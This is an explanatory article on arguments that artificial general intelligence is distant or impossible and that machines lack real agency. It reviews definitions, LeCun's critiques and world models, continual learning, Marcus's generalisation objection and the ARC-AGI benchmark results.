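# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is distant and that machines lack genuine agency

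## What do the sceptics claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it. When one of them, OpenAI, released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent, as the science journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Many researchers and philosophers disagree, and they make three separate claims, each with its own arguments. Some expect AGI to take decades. Others hold that no computer will ever have general intelligence, or that computers, however capable, only appear to act.

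### How current systems work

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that predict text. Developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This training eventually enables the network to continue almost any text, but not yet to answer questions reliably. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems, often in mathematics or programming, where software can check the result, and is adjusted towards the attempts that earned a reward. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-5.5, its April 2026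 model, but *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* outlines the usual process, with data from the web, licensing partners, users and human trainers, followed by reinforcement learning that trained the model to reason before responding.

A model trained in this way still only produces text. To turn it into an AI agent, developers put it in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs a request, for instance to run a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce its next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so anything the system picks up during the task is lost afterwards unless it is saved. "Agent" is an engineering term here and doesn't settle whether the system has agency, meaning the capacity to act rather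 than merely be a place where things happen.

Current AI systems are more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* uses an index that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) into one number. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In December 2025 the testing organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours (cited in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). Several stronger models have come out since then.

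Some sceptics use the newest systems every day. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field of AGI research, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself. He values it for working faster than he can, but still finds no creative spark in it.

### What counts as AGI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote the most abstract of the well-known definitions. "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", they proposed in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), and they turned the sentence into a formula:

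Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that gives rewards. The sum covers every computable environment, meaning every one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. No general procedure exists for calculating K, so nobody can work out a system's exact score. The formula also sets no threshold for human-level intelligence, so it cannot by itself settle whether AGI has arrived. It also ignores efficiency. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter called adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong".

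OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Their own working definition keeps the economic criterion but emphasises measurable performance and leaves aside whether a system pursues goals autonomously. This omission matters a good deal to anyone who thinks that machines cannot have goals.

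*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace such phrases with a test score. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, from the most widely used psychological theory of human abilities, gives each a weight of 10 per cent, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 per cent is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, as one would expect of a network whose weights stay fixed in use. The definition leaves out physical skills and does not measure economic value. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only those two models, so the 57 per cent figure describes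 a model from 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.

Forecasters often define artificial general intelligence by the jobs a system could do. In one definition that Sarma and colleagues list, a system must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In another, it must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Others fall between the two and require a system to be better than most professionals at all non-physical work.

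A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a machine does most office work better than the people now paid to do it, but starts each morning with no memory of the day before, so its users have to leave it notes. It would arguably meet OpenAI's definition, but it could not score above 90 per cent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A machine with the mind of a bright graduate who has never learned a trade would score 100 per cent on that scale and count as AGI. Yet it would not diagnose as well as a good surgeon or draft a contract as well as a good lawyer, and there may be few jobs in which it would outperform current workers.

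The same thing happens with real systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the main families of definition, only those based on task performance supported it. The claim failed on the psychological scale just described and on Google DeepMind's "levels", which put frontier models on the lowest rung, "Emerging AGI". It also failed on AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The result for the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Some of the results are now out of date, though the definitions would still measure different things if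 every score rose. The failure on Chollet's definition, for example, rests on a best competition score of 24 per cent on a kind of puzzle at which newer models do much better.

Part of the trouble is that people confuse generality with level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the two are independent. A pocket calculator beats any person at one narrow task, whereas the early language models could be asked nearly anything but were poor at nearly everything. Because of that generality, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, disagrees because he considers efficiency part of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's definition does not. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than people are and would have read far less, yet would learn and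 reason better. If he is right, needing most of the internet to learn counts against a system's intelligence.

### Is the term too vague to forecast?

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025), two long-standing critics of the AI industry, write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning", that it refers to no particular technology now in prospect, and that the people who define it mostly do so to serve their own financial interests. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI made the test for AGI whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. They remark that this test is at least clear. It is a poor test of intelligence, however, because a company could earn that sum from a narrow product, and a machine as intelligent as any human might earn nothing.

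Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left in 2025 to found his own company, objects to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). He argues that human intelligence is not general either. In February 2026 he said we think it is because the only problems we can imagine are those we can understand (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead.

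Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give a longer version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that outside that range we are bad even at things we admire ourselves for. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best chess player in history by human standards, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. They then require any definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and reject all the popular ones. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. Definitions modelled on humans are inconsistent, because they call something specialised "general". Their table lists OpenAI's definition twice, once under another paper's name, and rejects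 it for a different reason each time.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough, and that under real limits we handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right about that, but it does little to support the sceptics' case. The forecast that machines will match people at the things people do does not depend on people being able to do everything, and LeCun himself accepts that forecast in the long run. According to a slide of his reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he expects machines eventually to surpass us in every domain where humans are intelligent. The proposed replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence",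 is also open to the charge of vagueness. It means intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything "important" that we can do, and "important" is no easier to define than "economically valuable".

The complaint is valid against anyone who gives a date for AGI without defining it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting websites avoid the problem by writing exact criteria for each question, but Sarma and colleagues observe that these questions describe something narrower and probably easier than what most people mean by AGI. They also find that even with a shared definition, people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The vagueness is therefore a reason to ask each forecaster what would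 count as AGI, but clearing it up would leave most of the dispute over timelines (forecasts of when AGI or a stated milestone will arrive) unresolved.

### Distant, impossible, or no agent at all

LeCun is the best-known proponent of the view that AGI is not close. He called people who predict it within a year or two "completely delusional", in remarks reported by The Decoder. He thinks that language models are a dead end because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and that progress needs "a paradigm change", as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*. His company is working on an alternative, systems built around an internal model of how an environment behaves, known as a world model. Because his argument is about the present method, he could change his estimate if someone found a better one next year, without giving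 up any of his other beliefs.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible, because human intelligence belongs to a kind of complex system that no mathematics we have can model well enough for a computer to reproduce it. In their view, larger models, new designs and more time would not change this. Their claim is much stronger than Yann LeCun's and needs a different kind of support, because even good evidence that today's systems fail at some task cannot show that all possible systems will.

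The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that algorithms will not lead to AGI because they lack agency. In his view, living things have goals because they make and maintain themselves. An algorithm does not, so what engineers call an agent only imitates one. Whether his conclusion about AGI follows depends on the definition. It follows if AGI must form and pursue its own goals, as some definitions require. But if AGI means doing most paid work as well as people do it, it could be built in Jaeger's lifetime even if he is right about agency.

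Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argues that AI has a kind of agency but no intelligence behind it. He grants it agency because these systems interact with their surroundings, adapt and get things done with some independence. In his view, a chatbot that books a flight has acted without understanding anything, whereas Jaeger holds that it has not acted.

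## Why might language models never become general intelligences?

LeCun thinks language models are a dead end because of how they learn. Several other sceptics also object to how they learn, but disagree about what is wrong. Some blame the text that models learn from, while others blame the way models produce answers, the lack of feedback from the world, or the fixed weights. If nobody can fix the fault, more data and computing power will not turn a language model into AGI, although another kind of system might become one.

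### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text used to train a large language model with the data a young child takes in through sight. Developers train a model on roughly 20 trillion tokens, close to all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, nearly twice as much as the model. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of November 2026, quotes him as concluding that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

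The result depends heavily on the inputs, and LeCun has changed them. In March 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he assumed 20 MB a second and a model trained on 20 TB of text, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the model. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 MB a second, which gives the child 58 TB, about the same as the model. His present figure is reasonable. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea-pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 MB. But at these rates the child and the model have received roughly similar amounts of data, so the amount can't explain why the child understands gravity and the model, if LeCun is right, does not.

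Bytes are also a poor measure of information. What a child sees at one moment is almost the same as what it saw a moment before, and software can shrink a video to a hundredth of its raw size with little visible loss, but text shrinks much less. Fridman made a similar point to LeCun, saying that people have already compressed what they know into language, so a byte of text may be worth many bytes of vision. LeCun answered that language is only a rough description of what we perceive, and that we plan physical tasks with mental models that have little to do with words. He accepts that video is redundant but thinks it is full of evidence about how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (July 2026).

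Meta trained the video model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and it is still far from a toddler's grasp of the world. If models lacked only visual data, video models should have overtaken toddlers by now. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason without any of the 115 TB of visual data. LeCun told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision, which may explain how they do it. If so, sight isn't essential, and the argument is about contact with the world in general.

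A better version of the argument is that text leaves out much of what everybody knows, because people rarely write it down. LeCun thinks most of what babies learn about objects is absent from text. Fridman replied that a model could infer it from indirect evidence, such as the jokes people would make if he knocked his mug off the table.

Experiments on small models give each side some support. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed to fit the altered board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid routes, but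 the map they reconstructed from its outputs contained streets that do not exist, and its routes often failed once they added detours. A network trained only on text can therefore form an internal model of what the text describes, though that model may be less accurate than the network's answers suggest.

Today's leading models no longer learn from text alone, because they also train on images. LeCun told Fridman that such extensions were "basically hacks", because developers convert the images into tokens and feed them to a system that was never built to understand the world. He may be right, but the calculation about the four-year-old doesn't support that objection.

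### Do errors pile up?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, the formula gives 37 per cent for n = 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. LeCun (2024) showed it in a lecture at the University of Washington, on a slide where he called these models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

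The algebra is correct but rests on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption", and his September 2025 slides state the assumption beside the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

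The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 1 per cent chance of getting back on track at each later token. Over a long answer, the probability of being on track settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 91 per cent, and is the same after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000. Miranda proposes fitting both kinds of curve to real systems that have an automatic checker, but reports no results.

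Reasoning models provide a rough test of LeCun's formula. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these language models to write out long intermediate working before they answer. In that working, the models often try an approach, find a mistake and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, R1-Zero, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, while its typical response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If LeCun's formula described this model, longer responses should have made it worse. The LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same point more generally, that the probability of error can fall as well as rise when a model can revise a wrong answer.

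Reasoning models also weaken a related argument. LeCun told Fridman that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, whereas people think longer about harder problems. That is true of each token, but a reasoning model can spend more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens, perhaps fifty thousand instead of fifty. In a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024) listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines among the things language models are not good for. Language models now routinely use search engines. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

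LeCun's current position is more careful. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs" and perform only a primitive kind of search. He would rather have a system search in an abstract space than among strings of words. The distinction is fair, but it narrows his claim. If only "pure" language models are doomed, the formula is of little use for judging the systems that companies are now building. The formula is still a useful warning about long tasks in which nothing shows the model that it has gone wrong. For example, a bad assumption in a business plan, unlike an error that crashes a program, may not become clear for a year.

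### Predicting consequences instead of words

LeCun's alternative is the world model, which he defined in a lecture as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state (Brown University, 2026). A system with a good world model can plan by predicting where various sequences of actions would lead and carrying out the one that ends closest to its target.

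The obvious way to build a model of the physical world is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, much as a language model predicts the next token. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues tried this for about ten years and failed. A language model can assign a probability to every possible token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible frame. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine the texture of the carpet about to appear, so a network that has to predict it produces a blurry average.

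LeCun's solution is called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what the system has observed into a list of numbers, which serves as an abstract description. During training, an encoder also does this for what the system has not yet observed, such as the next moments of a video. A second network, the predictor, then tries to predict the second description from the first. Because it predicts the description rather than the pixels, the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without including the position and speed of every molecule. The main difficulty is that the encoder can produce the same description for everything, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Researchers have to design the training to prevent this "collapse".

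Meta, LeCun's former employer, produced the best-known results. After learning from a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 trained on about 62 hours of robot data. It could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of tasks, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). The robot arms were in two laboratories from which it had received no training data. The tasks were simple and the settings controlled, but the results show that what a system learns from watching can help it to act. In October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues proposed H-JEPA, a version for longer plans. Its higher level predicts further ahead, and the level below uses those predictions as sub-goals.

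LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, has shown less so far, despite a reported $1 billion in initial funding. He says its video models can detect impossible events on screen. He also developed LeWorldModel with researchers at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila. According to French Tech Journal, it has only about 15 million weights, learns directly from pixels and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. The speed is useful, but it is little evidence of how much of the world such a system could come to understand. Outsiders can't judge much else, and ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) names AMI as a leading example of this secrecy. Nobody expects AMI to have a product to sell for around five years, according to the encyclopaedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*.

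Predicting in an abstract space also has problems, as JEPA models have tended to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* reports this tendency and describes a correction by LeCun and two colleagues. If a boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted, the corrected system attributes the two metres to a hidden current. It then adds the same two metres when it calculates where the boat would have gone if it had steered right. The method relies on short time steps, over which the effects of steering and current can be added together.

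It is also unsettled whether a world model should avoid producing images. In November 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal description and then reconstructs them as video so that people can check the predictions against real events, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

So far, world models have had some success with robot arms in laboratories, while language models do far more of the intellectual work that definitions of AGI mention. Even if LeCun's approach eventually succeeds, that would not prove that language models cannot become general intelligences.

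### Imitation without consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He disagrees with the many people who saw language models as the best confirmation of this argument. R&D World reports that he has publicly praised Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of these models, for making the case against them early.

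Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas intelligence depends on predicting what would happen. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model in its first stage of training predicts the next word of a document that somebody has already written, and its prediction changes nothing. Sutton also argues that a system without a goal in the world has no standard for judging one action better than another, so it cannot learn from experience which actions are right.

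This describes the first stage of training much better than the later ones. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the program runs or the proof is valid, regardless of what a person would have written. Sutton granted that a system looking for a proof can have a goal. But he sees mathematics as working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

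Patel thinks imitation and experience complement each other. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from human games before playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best players. Its successor AlphaZero did better without any human games, but starting from human games had also worked.

Reinforcement learning only partly addresses Sutton's objection. Developers still choose the problems and write the tests that score the model's work. This works well for programming but badly for teaching or negotiation, where results arrive late and people disagree about what counts as success. The model also normally stops learning from its actions when training ends.

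### Learning on the job

Patel's own doubts come from language models' inability to learn on the job. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his podcast. They did some of the work passably but never got better at it, whereas a human editor learns what the audience likes and notices their own mistakes. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. However good the instructions, nobody would learn to play. His estimate for when AI would learn on the job as easily as a person was 2032.

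Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, identified a similar problem when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He estimated that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn from experience while in use. For example, a model won't remember next week what someone tells it today.

Developers could in principle keep adjusting the weights after release, but a network uses the same weights for many things, so new training tends to damage old skills. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After they trained a model on new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the small part of its memory most relevant to the new facts, it learned just as much and the score fell by 11 per cent. In *Self-Distillation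 Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model that was given a worked example to teach the same model without the example. The student learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

These are real advances on a problem that sceptics sometimes describe as untouched. But the researchers chose the skills and prepared the examples, whereas a new employee learns hundreds of small things from remarks that nobody intended as training. Commercial systems mostly use a simpler method, saving notes and loading the relevant ones into the model's input next time. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferred invoice format, but less well for skills that take practice, such as playing the saxophone.

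By December 2025 Patel had not changed his mind. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought that continual learning like a human's might take another five to ten years. Karpathy, who had recently been cautious about the tools, did change his opinion of them. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from doing most of his programming by hand to leaving about 80 per cent of it to AI agents. His experience shows how useful a model can be without continual learning, but not that the problem has been solved.

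Some sceptics make the stronger claim that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a system that learns slowly lacks it, no matter how many skills it acquires. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in December 2018 after imitating human players and then practising for the equivalent of up to 200 years per agent, whereas the professionals had needed a few years. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV reported one reader's reply that the teenager had already had 17 years of training.

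The reader has a point, and evolution did some of the work before that, but the gap is still large. How much it matters depends on the task. A company has to pay for slow learning only once, because it can then copy the trained model as often as it likes. This helps with a lot of ordinary work, but not where data are scarce or private, as with psychotherapy sessions, or where the task changes faster than anyone can collect new examples. In late 2025 some sceptics also argued that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim hard to defend.

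### Unfamiliar problems

Marcus's main objection is that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data. He has been making it since 1998, when he described a small network he had trained to copy binary numbers. He used only even numbers, which end in 0, and when he gave it an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A person would see at once that the rule was "copy the input", but the network had learned each digit separately, and the last one had always been 0 in training.

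Marcus thinks modern models have the same fault on a larger scale. According to R&D World, his examples in an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society included models that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three. He favours hybrid systems with different parts for different kinds of thinking. LeCun describes a similar weakness. He says developers can train a model on the questions people usually ask, but there will always be many unusual ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid when it gets one.

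In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, seemed to confirm this. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions.

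On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Even when the researchers supplied the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size.

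Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus listed as co-author. He objected that Apple had made the models write out every move, so long solutions exceeded their output limit. When he asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they wrote one. He also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving versions of the river puzzle that have no solution, which are those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

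Lawsen later said he meant the paper as a joke, and it contains errors, but he was right about the river-crossing puzzle. His point about output length holds for 15 discs, which need 32,767 moves, but it doesn't explain the failures at ten discs. Those need 1,023 moves, which fit easily into the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed if each move takes about ten tokens.

LeCun's formula suggests another explanation. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right and never corrects itself will finish the ten-disc puzzle only 36 per cent of the time, even if it understands the puzzle perfectly. But small errors can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed a river crossing that takes only 11. The Apple group suspected that the model had seen few of the larger river puzzles in training because they are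 rare on the internet, an explanation that fits Marcus's argument.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited the river-crossing puzzles to solvable ones, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

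Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then got a language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They told the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and sampled several responses for each move until one answer was clearly ahead. This shows that errors need not accumulate, even over a million steps, if the system around the model catches them. But Marcus doubts that a model could find the method for a problem unlike anything it has seen. The experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers supplied the method and the puzzle's solution is in many textbooks.

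## Do test scores and mathematical proofs show that AGI is near?

Ordinary exams can't settle Marcus's doubt that a model could find the method for a truly unfamiliar problem, because a model that has read most of the internet may have read the answers too. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different kind of test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at chess or law exams says little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with training data. What matters is how little practice a system needs. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Without its weightings, his formula comes to

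Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from what the system practised on. Priors are what the system knew before it started learning, and experience is what it took in while learning. If one person reaches a given standard in French after a year and another reaches it after ten, the first has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense.

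### Puzzles made to be unfamiliar

The test that Chollet published with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones should help very little.

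OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020. In December 2024 the company's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, three months later. Its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on its context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but at launch language models scored zero and reasoning models scored below 10 per cent. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, reached 24 per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

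ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level is based on the square of the ratio of a human's move count to the system's, so a system that needs ten times as many moves as a person earns only 1 per cent. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's corrected figures, the best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July.

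On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model each new state of the game and passes back its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher one came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier moves and results that the model can draw on. A sceptic can fairly say that engineers supplied part of the performance. But the gap also suggests that Astra could already work out most of the games and was losing points because it lost track of what it had found, which is a smaller fault than being unable to learn.

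The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. That fits Chollet's December 2024 criterion that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, a solved test is mainly a reason to write another. But each new version of the test has lasted less time than the one before. About five years passed between the release of the first version and o3's result, eleven months between the second and Deep Think's, and less than six months between the third and Astra's.

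None of these scores quite measures efficiency as Chollet's formula defines it, because nobody counts the experience that the formula puts in the denominator. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and that model would deserve less credit for the same score.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Their definition requires breadth and reasonable depth, but not perfection, since no person has mastered every field. Their evidence included a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell people from machines. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

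Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal and then published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen's group mistook "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" for intelligence. They point out that a much cruder program, Eugene Goostman, had reportedly already passed the Turing test by exploiting its judges' gullibility. They also compare language models to pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly.

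Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two often gave the same ratings, but the ratings alone didn't show how differently they handled thin or conflicting evidence. People tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty.

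That weakness is real, but it is a weakness in behaviour that a better test could detect, so it doesn't support the broader complaint that Chen's group looked at behaviour instead of the underlying mechanism. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard for AGI, yet that definition is entirely about behaviour. Their case is stronger where they say models lack flexibility and reliability, because others can check this.

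### When a test becomes a target

The reply also warns that developers train models to do well on benchmarks, and the history of SWE-bench, a popular programming test, supports this. Each problem is a real issue reported in an open-source project, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the project's own tests. By early 2026 the best models scored around 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. That February, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified results.

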